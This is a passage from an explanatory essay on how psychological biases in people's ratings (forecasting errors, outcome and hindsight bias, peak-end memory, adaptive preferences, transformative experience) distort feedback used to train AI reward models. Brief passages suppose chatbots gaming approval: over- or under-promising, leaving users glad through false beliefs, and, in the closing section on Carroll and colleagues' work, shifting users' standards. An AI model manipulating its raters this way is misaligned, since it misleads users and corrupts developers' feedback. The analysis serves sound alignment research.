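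Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, studied how well people predict their feelings on ordinary days. Each evening for a week, 209 people in Australia predicted how they would feel the next day, then rated their feelings during that day and at the end of it. On a scale from 0 to 100, they overestimated positive feelings by about 3 points and negative feelings by about 6, compared with ratings made during the day. Compared with ratings made at the end of the day, they overestimated positive feelings by about 2 points and predicted negative feelings accurately on average.

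In a second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to at the start of each day for two weeks and predicted how it would make them feel. On a five-point scale, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15.

People can rank their options incorrectly even when their forecasts have small average errors. Moeck and colleagues distinguish absolute accuracy, which is how close a forecast is to the later feeling, from relative accuracy, which is whether higher forecasts go with stronger feelings. They cite a meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling that found forecasts generally inaccurate in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms. In their own study, higher forecasts also went with stronger feelings, but the relationship was fairly weak. When someone predicted that tomorrow would be 10 points more positive than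 her average, her end-of-day rating was only about 3 points above average.

A rough calculation from these results, assuming that forecasts and feelings both follow a bell curve, suggests that a person's forecasts would put two of her days in the right order about 58 to 60% of the time, and two unpleasant events about 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These figures probably understate people's ability to choose between known options, because a day can go badly for reasons nobody could have predicted the evening before, and the ratings are imprecise. Still, "relative accuracy" does not mean that people nearly always know which option they will prefer.

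### Which errors would reverse a choice

If a person's predictions multiply every feeling by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, her options stay in the same order. Exaggeration still changes the choice rates given by the Bradley-Terry formula, because it widens the gap between scores. If people expect every feeling to be twice as strong as it will be, a gap of 1 becomes 2, and the share choosing the better option rises from 73% to 88%. The reward model would rank the options correctly but overstate how much better one is.

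Overestimating how much more enjoyable one option will be can change which option a person chooses when they weigh enjoyment against something they don't exaggerate, such as money. Suppose an expensive television would give a buyer 3 points more enjoyment than a cheaper one, but the extra cost matters to her as much as 4 points of enjoyment. She should buy the cheaper one, but if she expects the expensive one to give her 6 points more, she will buy that instead.

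People's choices can also change if they exaggerate how bad outcomes will feel more than how good ones will. Many people refuse a 50-50 bet unless the possible win is about twice the possible loss. *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) found that people expected to dwell on losses more than they did and underestimated how readily they would rationalise them. Suppose a bet gives an equal chance of winning $15 or losing $10. If losing a dollar feels twice as bad as winning one feels good, the bet is worth ½ × 15 − ½ × 20 = −2.5, and a person should refuse it. If losing a dollar would really feel only as bad as winning one feels good, the bet is worth ½ × 15 − ½ × 10 = 2.5, and refusing it is a mistake.

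This imbalance doesn't appear everywhere. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* (2022) studied how people felt when others accepted or rejected their proposals for dividing something. In the first study, 42 people overestimated their good feelings after a success by 0.70 points and their bad feelings after a failure by 0.51. In the second, with 96 people, the errors were 0.60 and 0.49. Errors this similar would rarely change a choice unless the options were already close.

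More generally, if option A would feel better than option B, a person will pick B only when she overestimates B relative to A by more than the true difference between them. Prediction errors are therefore most likely to change close choices. Annotators often compare two competent replies, and the consequences of following them may differ very little. A small error about one reply could then reverse their ranking, though a large error shared by both would not.

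Fernandez-Duque and Landers cite evidence that people underestimate how much they will regret following bad advice and overestimate how much they will regret refusing good advice. Both errors favour following advice. Suppose a chatbot's recommendation has a 50% chance of being good. Following it when it is bad would bring 6 points of regret, and refusing it when it is good would bring 4. The expected regret is 3 points for following the advice and 2 for refusing, so a person who wants to minimise regret should refuse. If she instead expects 4 points of regret from following bad advice and 6 from refusing good advice, she will follow it. She could make this mistake even if she knew exactly how reliable the chatbot was. A developer who trained on her choice would then reward the chatbot for advice she would have done better to ignore.

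## What shapes a reaction once the outcome is known

A developer could avoid errors in people's forecasts by asking for their reactions after they know how things turned out. But a person's reaction also depends on what she expected, what else might have happened, how responsible she feels and when someone asks her. Averaging many reactions cancels out the influences that vary by chance from person to person, but not those that push most people in the same direction.

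### How the same payoff can feel different

In *Decision Affect Theory*, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) showed students gambles one at a time. A pointer spun on a pie chart and stopped at a win or a loss, and the students rated their feelings from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated). The students had not chosen the gambles, so they had little reason for regret.

Surprise made every feeling stronger. On average, students rated a win of $56.70 at 36 when its probability was 94%, but at 46 when it was 9%. They even enjoyed an unexpected win of $5.40 more than an expected win of $9.70. A result of $0 pleased those who had escaped a loss and disappointed those who had missed a win.

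To explain these patterns, Mellers and colleagues proposed a formula. Suppose a gamble has two possible outcomes, A and B, and A occurs. In the notation of Mellers (2004), in *Pleasure, Utility, and Choice*, the feeling about A is

R_A = J[u_A + d(u_A − u_B) × (1 − s_A)]

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities of the two outcomes, and s_A is how likely the person thought A was, so 1 − s_A measures her surprise. The function d raises the total when A is the better outcome and lowers it when A is the worse. J is a linear function that converts the total to the rating scale.

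In a second experiment, with 47 students, both outcomes of each two-outcome gamble were wins or losses rather than $0. Students reacted mainly to whether they had received the better or the worse outcome, and the size of the gap mattered little. Mellers and colleagues therefore set d to one fixed amount for the better outcome and another for the worse, which they estimated at 29 and −41. They put the utility of winning $8 at about 16.5 and that of losing $8 at about −16.2. When the odds are even, 1 − s_A is ½, so winning $8 when the alternative was losing $32 gives 16.5 + ½ × 29 = 31. The four cases are:

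| Result | Alternative | Formula, before conversion by J | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won $8 | Losing $32 | 31.0 | 26 |
| Won $8 | Winning $32 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Lost $8 | Losing $32 | −1.7 | 3 |
| Lost $8 | Winning $32 | −36.7 | −26 |

The same $8 win was pleasant in one gamble and neutral in another. Students who lost $8 but avoided losing $32 felt slightly better than those who won $8 but missed out on winning $32. A developer who saw only those two sets of ratings would conclude that losing $8 is better than winning $8.

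Averaging over everyone who plays a gamble removes part of this effect. In an even bet, half of the players get the better outcome and half get the worse, so their elation and disappointment partly cancel. They don't cancel completely because the disappointment is stronger, and the average here is ½ × ½ × 29 − ½ × ½ × 41 = −3. Uncertain options therefore get lower ratings than their payoffs alone would justify, however many people respond. Mellers describes the same imbalance among people on a weight-loss programme, who felt slightly pleased when they beat their weekly goal by a pound and quite unhappy when they missed it by a pound. A developer should correct for this imbalance if she wants to estimate the payoff, but not if she wants to measure how the gamble felt, since disappointment is part of that experience.

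### Expectations and momentary happiness

Other researchers have studied how feelings build up and fade over a series of outcomes. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, they asked, "How happy are you right now?" This formula fitted the answers best:

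Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

The sums run over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR is the sure amount, if the person chose it. EV is the gamble's average payoff, if she chose the gamble instead. RPE, the reward prediction error, is the gamble's actual payoff minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how much each term matters, and w₀ is her baseline. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older events count less.

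The effect of a reward on happiness was multiplied by γ, which averaged 0.61, with each later trial, so £1 received five trials earlier had about 8% (0.61⁵) of the effect of £1 just received. People made money during the session, but their average happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, which was not a significant change. If someone asks a buyer how happy she is a month after a purchase, the purchase may have very little effect on her answer. Averaging many answers would reduce the influence of everything else in buyers' lives, but it would not increase the remaining effect of the purchase.

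Rutledge and colleagues also found that w₃ was larger than w₂, which means that expecting a good result makes people happier while they wait but less happy once they know it. Suppose that w₂ is 4 and w₃ is 8, and leave out forgetting. A television turns out to be worth 3 to its buyer. If a chatbot led her to expect 5, her happiness is 4 × 5 = 20 points above baseline before it arrives and 4 × 5 + 8 × (3 − 5) = 4 points above baseline afterwards. If it led her to expect 1, her happiness is 4 points above baseline before and 20 after. Feedback given before the outcome would therefore favour a chatbot that promises too much, while feedback given after it would favour one that promises too little.

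When people's expectations are right on average, their prediction errors average zero. Averaging reactions to a gamble therefore removes the effect of luck and leaves w₂ × EV above baseline, which ranks gambles correctly. If a chatbot inflates every user's expectations by an amount k, the average reaction falls by (w₃ − w₂) × k, and averaging over more users doesn't correct this. The penalty is useful when it discourages false promises, but the same formula also rewards a chatbot for making good products sound mediocre, at least among users who buy them anyway.

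The basic pattern has held up well. In a smartphone version with 18,420 players, Rutledge and colleagues divided the data into 92 groups and found that all three weights were positive in every group, and that prediction errors outweighed expectations in all but one. FORRT's catalogue lists a preregistered 2021 replication that mostly confirmed the study's findings. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* reports the same order of weights in four more datasets.

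Researchers agree less about which surprises matter. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a prize was unrelated to the chance of winning it. Participants' happiness depended on whether winning was surprising, not on whether the amount was surprising. All these studies used small stakes, and participants in most of them were told the odds, which a chatbot's users rarely know.

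The wording of the question may matter just as much. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, had people choose between two pictures that paid out money and then showed them what both had paid. They estimated how much of the effect on people's feelings came from the reward itself, from the gap between reward and expectation, and from comparison with the other picture:

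| | Reward | Gap from expectation | Comparison with the other picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 people rated how they currently felt | 18% | 50% | 24% |
| 191 people rated how the choice or outcome made them feel | 71% | 4% | 9% |

The two experiments also had different payoffs, so the wording may not explain the whole change. Still, Parr and colleagues had expected a question about the outcome to draw attention to the reward. A question about the outcome seems better for a developer who wants to know about a product.

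Parr and colleagues' third experiment suggests that such feelings also affect later choices. On each trial, 421 people saw a box worth either +$2 or −$2, then chose a picture worth at most five cents. They received either the box's amount or the picture's payoff, at random. Missing out on a +$2 box made people feel worse about the picture's payoff, although the box had nothing to do with the picture. People later favoured pictures that had been followed by better feelings, as well as those that had paid more. A buyer's next purchase is therefore not a fully independent check on her rating of the last one.

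### Feeling responsible for the result

When people choose a gamble themselves, they can also compare its result with what the other gamble would have paid. If the other gamble paid C, Mellers adds a third term:

R_A(C) = J[u_A + d(u_A − u_B) × (1 − s_A) + r(u_A − u_C) × (1 − s_A s_C)]

The function r represents regret when C is better than A and rejoicing when C is worse, and the last bracket measures how surprising the combination of A and C was. In these experiments, losing $8 had an average rating of 10 when both comparisons were losses of $32, while winning $8 averaged only 3 when both were wins of $32. Mellers reports that regret is often stronger than disappointment and suggests that this may be because people feel some control over the result.

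Who made the decision could affect how users rate an assistant. Suppose one chatbot tells users which television to buy and another lists three and lets them choose. After a bad purchase, users of the first can blame the chatbot, while users of the second may blame themselves. The second chatbot could get better ratings for equally bad televisions, and averaging over its users wouldn't remove the difference, because all of them made their own choice. A developer might do better to ask users separately about the product, the advice and their own decision.

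People can regret a choice without seeing the alternative. According to Sanchez (2022), in *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret*, being able to observe a forgone option may reduce regret compared with not knowing about it. This complicates the simple version of regret theory, in which an option causes no regret if nobody sees its result. For example, someone who chooses between two televisions and never learns how the other one performed may imagine that it was perfect.

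### Good advice with a bad result

Suppose an assistant advises users to take a bet that pays +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, when the alternative is a sure 0. The bet is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 on average, so the advice is good for anyone who can afford the loss. Yet one user in five will lose 10 and probably react badly.

If 1,000 users take separate bets and each gives a rating equal to her payoff, about 800 will report +10 and 200 will report −10. The average will be close to 6, so the developer will correctly rank the bet above the sure 0. But this only works if the outcomes are independent. If all 1,000 users buy the same share on the same day, there is a 20% chance that they all lose and the developer receives 1,000 ratings of −10 because of one unlucky event.

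Averaging also fails if the ratings don't reflect the size of the outcome. Consider a second bet that has a 95% chance of paying +1 and a 5% chance of paying −100. Its expected value is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, so the advice to take it is bad. But if users can only give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, 95% of them will approve, compared with 80% for the good bet. Ratings from more users would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

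People tend to judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds, which psychologists call outcome bias. Asking users whether advice was good, rather than whether they are happy, may therefore not avoid these problems. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician's decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

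Across all the comparable cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the bias. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

Another of their experiments used gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision maker had extra information. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and 40 students rated the reasoning behind his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, it was 15.1 if the students learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. Their ratings therefore depended on the gamble's outcome even when he had turned the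 gamble down.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the students in 1988, most of these people thought outcomes should count. Only 44 said outcomes definitely or probably should not count, and even in this group the average rating was higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

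Judging advice by its result can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can be evidence about what the decision maker knew. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be competent, with advice that works 80% of the time, or incompetent, with advice that works 40% of the time. After one failure, the probability that it is competent falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%, so she has good reason to lower her rating. If she already knew how likely the advice was to work, and lowered her rating just because it failed, that would be outcome bias.

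Averaging reduces this bias but may not remove it. If the people in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment had seen successes and failures at the stated rate, their average rating would have been 0.92 × 1.78 + 0.08 × 0.68 = 1.69. This average is unbiased only if people who didn't know the result would also have given 1.69, and the experiment had no such group. With real operations, the average would also lack ratings from patients who died, since they could not fill in the questionnaire.

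### Remembering the odds differently

People who know an outcome also tend to think that it was more predictable than it was, an error called hindsight bias. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the bias remained.

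Hindsight bias changes the odds people remember, whereas outcome bias can occur even when they remember the odds perfectly. A user who lost the bet that paid +10 or −10 might come to believe that the chance of losing was 50% rather than 20%. At 50%, the bet was worth 0 and the advice was no better than the alternative. Winners make the opposite error, so the errors partly cancel in an average, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. A better remedy than averaging is to save each user's prediction and show it to her later, as with forecasts of feelings.

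### Remembering an experience by its worst moment and its end

A rating given after an experience depends on memory, which is selective. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 students to hold a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 students chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

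The usual explanation is the peak-end rule. People remember an experience roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and give little weight to how long it lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect. Suppose the water at 14°C causes 8 points of pain and the slightly warmer water causes 5. The short trial, 60 seconds at 14°C, has a total of 60 × 8 = 480 point-seconds of pain. The long trial adds 30 seconds in the warmer water, which brings the total to 480 + 30 × 5 = 630. But the rule gives a remembered pain of 8 for the short trial and (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 for the long one.

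Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found a similar pattern among patients having a colonoscopy, which could be painful. The procedures lasted between 4 minutes and more than an hour, but their length had almost no relation to patients' later ratings of how bad the experience had been. In a later trial, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman randomly assigned 682 patients to either the normal procedure or one with a less painful period added at the end. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as somewhat less unpleasant.

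Suppose two people repair their dishwashers by following different instructions from a chatbot. One finishes in twenty minutes and the other in three hours, but both have the same worst moment and end up with a working machine. Their ratings may be nearly equal, although one set of instructions was far better. Averaging ratings from many users doesn't help, because most users neglect duration in the same way. A developer could instead record the time, or ask for ratings during the repair and add them up. The second method is close to how Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin proposed to measure experienced utility.

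Asking people what they would choose next time doesn't solve the problem either. The students chose the longer cold-water trial because they relied on their memories, so their choices had the same bias as their ratings.

### Liking an option because one chose it

People may also come to like an option more because they chose it. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each choose one of two to keep, and then asked for new ratings. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one. Many psychologists concluded that people reduce the discomfort of a hard choice by changing their preferences.

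In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same result could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true rating would be 7 for a toaster and 5 for a coffee maker, but she first gives both a 6. She then chooses the toaster because she prefers it. If her second ratings are accurate, the toaster rises by 1 and the coffee maker falls by 1. Her choice revealed a preference that her first ratings did not reflect, but the new ratings make it look as if choosing changed her mind.

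A larger sample doesn't remove this artefact. Because people don't choose at random, they tend to choose the item that the first rating undervalued through random error. Chen and Risen tested their argument by having some people rate the items twice before choosing. The ratings of the items that people later chose and rejected still moved apart, even though they had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause the change.

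Later studies subtracted the change found in such control groups from the change found when people chose after the first rating and before the second. A 2021 meta-analysis of these studies, by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, still found a moderate effect of choosing. So the criticism of the standard test was correct, but choosing does seem to change preferences. The criticism applies less to Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment, because both of their groups made a choice and only one could reverse it.

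This effect doesn't average out either, because most people come to like whatever they chose more. It does less harm when a developer compares buyers of one television with buyers of another, because both groups may overrate their own set equally. It would matter much more if the developer compared people who chose a television with people who received one as a gift.

### Regret about acting and not acting

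The kind of decision that people regret may change over time. In a 1994 study, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec asked 32 people to compare their biggest regret about something they had done with their biggest regret about something they had failed to do. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) reports that, for the past week, 53% regretted the action more and 47% the failure to act. For their whole lives, the figures were 16% and 84%.

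Gilovich and Medvec suggested several reasons why, in the long run, people regret what they didn't do more than what they did. People do more to repair the damage from an action or make peace with it. They also exaggerate how well things would have gone if they had acted, and the worries that once held them back seem less convincing years later. *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) describes a dispute over how much these long-term regrets hurt. Kahneman had argued that they are mostly wistful, and the paper reports three joint studies that settled part of the disagreement.

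Richardson and Gilovich tested the pattern at a science museum in Chicago, where 2,600 visitors answered the question about either the last few days or their whole lives. For the last few days, 58% regretted an action more. For their whole lives, the figure was 51%, not significantly different from half. The change was in the predicted direction, but only 7 percentage points instead of the original 37. Richardson and Gilovich suggest it was smaller because many visitors were children, who have had less time to develop old regrets.

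Other evidence is also mixed. FORRT's page *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* describes a 2022 replication by Yeung and Feldman that supported three of the original studies, with weaker effects, but not the one the museum repeated. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016) found that adults more often named a failure to act as a lifetime regret, but regretted actions slightly more intensely. They found no evidence that either kind of regret grew stronger or weaker with time. People reported less intense regret when they felt their decision had been justified.

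Suppose an assistant advises people on whether to leave their jobs. If the museum result applies to them, reactions collected within days will count somewhat more heavily against advice to leave than reactions collected years later. Surveying more people in the first week won't correct this, so the developer has to ask the same people again later to find out whether the early reaction lasts.

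## Whether later approval shows that an outcome was good

Suppose a developer deals with the distortions of luck, memory and timing. She waits until users' reactions have settled, shows them what they originally predicted, and averages over good and bad luck. Users who followed her chatbot's advice to change careers still say they are glad they did. She might reason as follows:

1. People know more about an outcome after living with it than they did when they chose it.
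2. When two of a person's judgements conflict, the better-informed one deserves more weight.
3. Later approval should therefore override an earlier preference.

This works for the 8K television because the buyer wanted the same thing before and after the purchase, and only her information changed. Changing careers is different because the users now know what the new job is like but not how the old one would have gone, and they may also have come to want different things from a job. It makes sense to replace a rough measurement with a precise one only if both measure the same thing, and a person who judges by new standards may not be correcting her old judgement.

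### Being glad of a bad choice

People often decide by imagining how they will feel afterwards. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of staying in to work on a paper instead of going to a film, because tomorrow she will be glad she worked. That seems sensible. She also imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby and knows that she would love the child and be glad it existed. If later gladness determines what the girl should do, she should conceive now.

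Harman thinks the girl should wait to have a child, because she would be better prepared for motherhood later and could finish her education first. But Harman doesn't think the girl would be wrong to be glad afterward if she didn't wait. As a mother, she could admit that waiting would have been better and still not wish she had waited, because she loves the particular child she had. Before conception there is no child to love, so she doesn't yet have this reason.

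The reasoning seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be in no worse a position to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs are always meant to be true and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because people come to love different people, and the people they love change too.

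In Harman's other main example, parents can choose a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. If they decline it, they and their grown-up child will probably be glad they did, since deafness will have shaped who the child has become. Harman argues that the parents should choose the implant anyway. She assumes that being deaf is worse than being hearing, which many deaf advocates reject. But the example of the fourteen-year-old is enough to refute the principle without this assumption.

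Even if the girl would be glad whatever she did, Harman argues that we can't identify the better choice by asking which would make her gladder. Harman gives the example of Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet if Mary had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, while if she stopped at four she would be only mildly glad, because love produces stronger gladness than prudence does.

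Later gladness is still evidence, since people are usually glad of a choice because it turned out better. Harman accepts gladness as a good reason to think the choice was better unless something defeats that reason. For example, the gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. An explorer who wrongly believes she has made a great discovery will be glad of a wasted expedition, and an assistant can likewise leave its users with false beliefs that make them glad of a bad outcome.

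A developer can use the list to judge how strongly later approval supports different kinds of advice. Few people become strongly attached to a dishwasher, so their approval of one is decent evidence that it was a good choice. People who followed advice to marry, emigrate or have children are likely to have formed the attachments that Harman describes, so their approval, even if sincere, is much weaker evidence that the advice was good.

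### When the outcome changes the standard

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The fox has what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is possible. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), distinguishes the fox from a Buddhist who deliberately trains himself to want less. The fox's desires shift without his knowledge, through a mechanism he doesn't control. Elster gives two reasons not to make satisfying such desires the goal. If people adapted completely to everything, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do. It also seems wrong to say that the fox loses nothing by going without grapes.

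Elster's first objection applies to a reward model. If users adapt fully to every outcome, they give every outcome the same rating, and the model learns that no advice is better than any other. Partial adaptation shrinks the differences between ratings. If people adapt more to some losses than to others, the ratings can also put outcomes in the wrong order.

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* identifies two main lines of criticism in this literature. Elster and his followers object that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who judge how well people live by what they are able to do and be, are more concerned with deprivation. Someone who has always been poor may report well-being "higher than the objective circumstances warrant", as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* puts it. Suppose a chatbot persuades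 a woman to stop applying for the jobs she wants. A year later, she says she never really wanted them and gives the advice a five-star rating.

But wanting something different after a setback isn't always a mistake. A runner who injures her knee may take up swimming and come to prefer it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference distinguishes good ones from bad ones. The swimmer knows why her tastes changed and is happy about it, whereas the woman who stopped applying might be dismayed if she saw how hers had changed. A developer could therefore ask users how they came to like an outcome and whether they endorse the change. Their answers would be more useful than a star rating, although a person's view of the change may itself have adapted.

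Some outcomes change people much more than a knee injury does. In a 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul called an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes her as a person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, for the first time. You learn what it is like and how much you value it, but you remain much the same person. Becoming a parent teaches you what that is like and may also change your core preferences and priorities.

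A person's reaction after tasting durian is better evidence of whether they like it than their guess beforehand. Becoming a parent also gives people information, but it changes how they evaluate that information. A single rating afterwards combines the two effects. If a man expected to dislike giving up evenings with his friends and now doesn't mind, he may have been wrong about how much those evenings meant to him, or they may have come to mean less.

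Paul concluded that people can't make such decisions rationally in the usual way, by picturing the outcomes and working out which they prefer. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that a woman can imagine pregnancy and parenthood, and that even if she couldn't, she could rely on what others tell her about their value. Harman also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they may mistake gladness that their children exist for evidence that having children was the better choice. A developer who collected parents' ratings would face the same difficulty, however many parents took part.

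### Weighing past, present and future selves

If neither the earlier nor the later judgement automatically wins, a compromise might give some weight to each. Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a company whose members are her selves at different times. The present self makes the decision on behalf of them all, using a weighted average of their utilities. With just a present and a later self,

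U(option) = w₁ × U_now(option) + w₂ × U_later(option)

where the weights add up to 1 and the later self is the one that the option would produce.

One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. Conservation suits her present values, but police work would teach her to value conformity, and she would then find it slightly more satisfying than she now finds conservation. Suppose conservation scores 7 both now and later, while police work scores 4 now and 8 later. If her present and later selves get equal weight, conservation scores 7 and police work scores ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 6. Police work scores higher only if her later self gets more than three-quarters of the weight. A developer who used only later ratings would give her later self all the weight and recommend police work.

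Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely two selves are connected. A self may count for more if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self, shares memories and beliefs with it, or has similar values. Another of his characters, Fernando, can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that in retirement he will want to keep the money for his children. The more strongly the retired Fernando would object, the further his values are from the present Fernando's, and the less his objection counts. A developer who applied this to training data would give approval less weight when the advice had changed the user a great deal, and would need a record of what users valued beforehand.

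Pettigrew agrees with Harman about cases like the fourteen-year-old's, but he thinks the mistake lies in the comparison. Someone who asks "Will I be glad?" judges both the outcome she gets and the alternative by the values she ends up with. Pettigrew would judge each outcome by the values she would have if she got it, and then compare the two.

His example is a cafeteria with two set menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then serves the chocolate. Diners who pick the first menu wish they had chocolate instead, while diners who pick the second are glad they didn't get the sorbet. Yet the first menu is obviously better, because its diners love what they are eating. On this view, it is better to ask users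 how good an outcome is than whether they are glad they didn't choose the other one.

The same distinction applies to Mary. Suppose that if she stops at four children, she will rate her life at 8 and the life she would have had with a fifth at 5. If she has the fifth, she will rate her life at 6 and life without that child at 0. She would be gladder of having the fifth child than of stopping at four, by 6 points rather than 3, but she would rate her life higher with four children, at 8 rather than 6. However, if love for the fifth child raised her rating of that life from 6 to 9, and her later self had enough weight, Pettigrew's method would recommend having the child. Harman would presumably still say that Mary should stop at four.

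Regret can mislead in the same way. Cheragh, a third character of Pettigrew's, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so far that she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had. Since she would regret either choice, her regret can't show that she chose wrongly. A developer who heard only from people who had written novels might conclude that people shouldn't write them.

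The method has drawbacks. It requires a common scale, so that an 8 from Aneri the police officer means the same as an 8 from Aneri today, and star ratings don't guarantee this. Someone also has to choose the weights. And if a pill made people easier to please, the method could count taking it as an improvement. The weight given to the present self limits this but doesn't rule it out.

### What a satisfied person may leave out

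Reactions can also be incomplete. A landlord may be delighted with a letter that a chatbot wrote to frighten a tenant into leaving, but the developer never hears from the tenant. Users don't see every result either. Someone who follows good advice on disposing of old paint will never find out that doing so kept the stream behind her house clean. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* explains that a person can get what she wants without feeling satisfied or even knowing that it has happened.

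People also knowingly give up happiness for other things. To measure how often, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 American adults by telephone, and 633 Cornell students. Across 13 hypothetical scenarios, people said which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night with a job that paid $140,000 and allowed 6.

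On average, people chose the option they expected to be better for their well-being 83% of the time. The exceptions mostly ran in one direction. These are some of the results for students, as percentages of those who expected a difference:

| X or Y | Expected X to be happier, chose Y | Expected Y to be happier, chose X |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | 23 | 1 |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 35 | 3 |
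| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 3 | 22 |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 12 | 5 |
| An apple or an orange | 3 | 2 |

Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit scenario as a check, since little besides enjoyment is at stake in it. If the mismatches came only from careless answers, this scenario should have produced about as many as the others.

The students also predicted how each option would affect eleven other parts of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped predict it. Across all ten student scenarios, adding the eleven other factors raised the share of variation explained only from 38% to 41%. For the choice between passion and career, it rose from 24% to 37%. Happiness ratings therefore seem to be a tolerable stand-in for what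 people want in minor matters, but a worse one in major life decisions.

Some psychologists think such gaps are errors that people make by giving too much weight to money and other things they can count. The students mostly disagreed. Only 7% said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret one. The study is limited because nobody had to live with a choice and people predicted their happiness instead of experiencing it. The gaps also shrank by about a third when separate groups answered the two questions. How often a gap appears also depends on which question a developer asks. In Denver, choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction 11% of the time, and with either measure of happiness 17% of the time.

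### Changing the person who gives the rating

So far, people's standards have changed as a by-product of what happened to them. A system trained on their approval could also learn to change those standards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to analyse this. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues write the reward as

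R_θ(s, a, s′)

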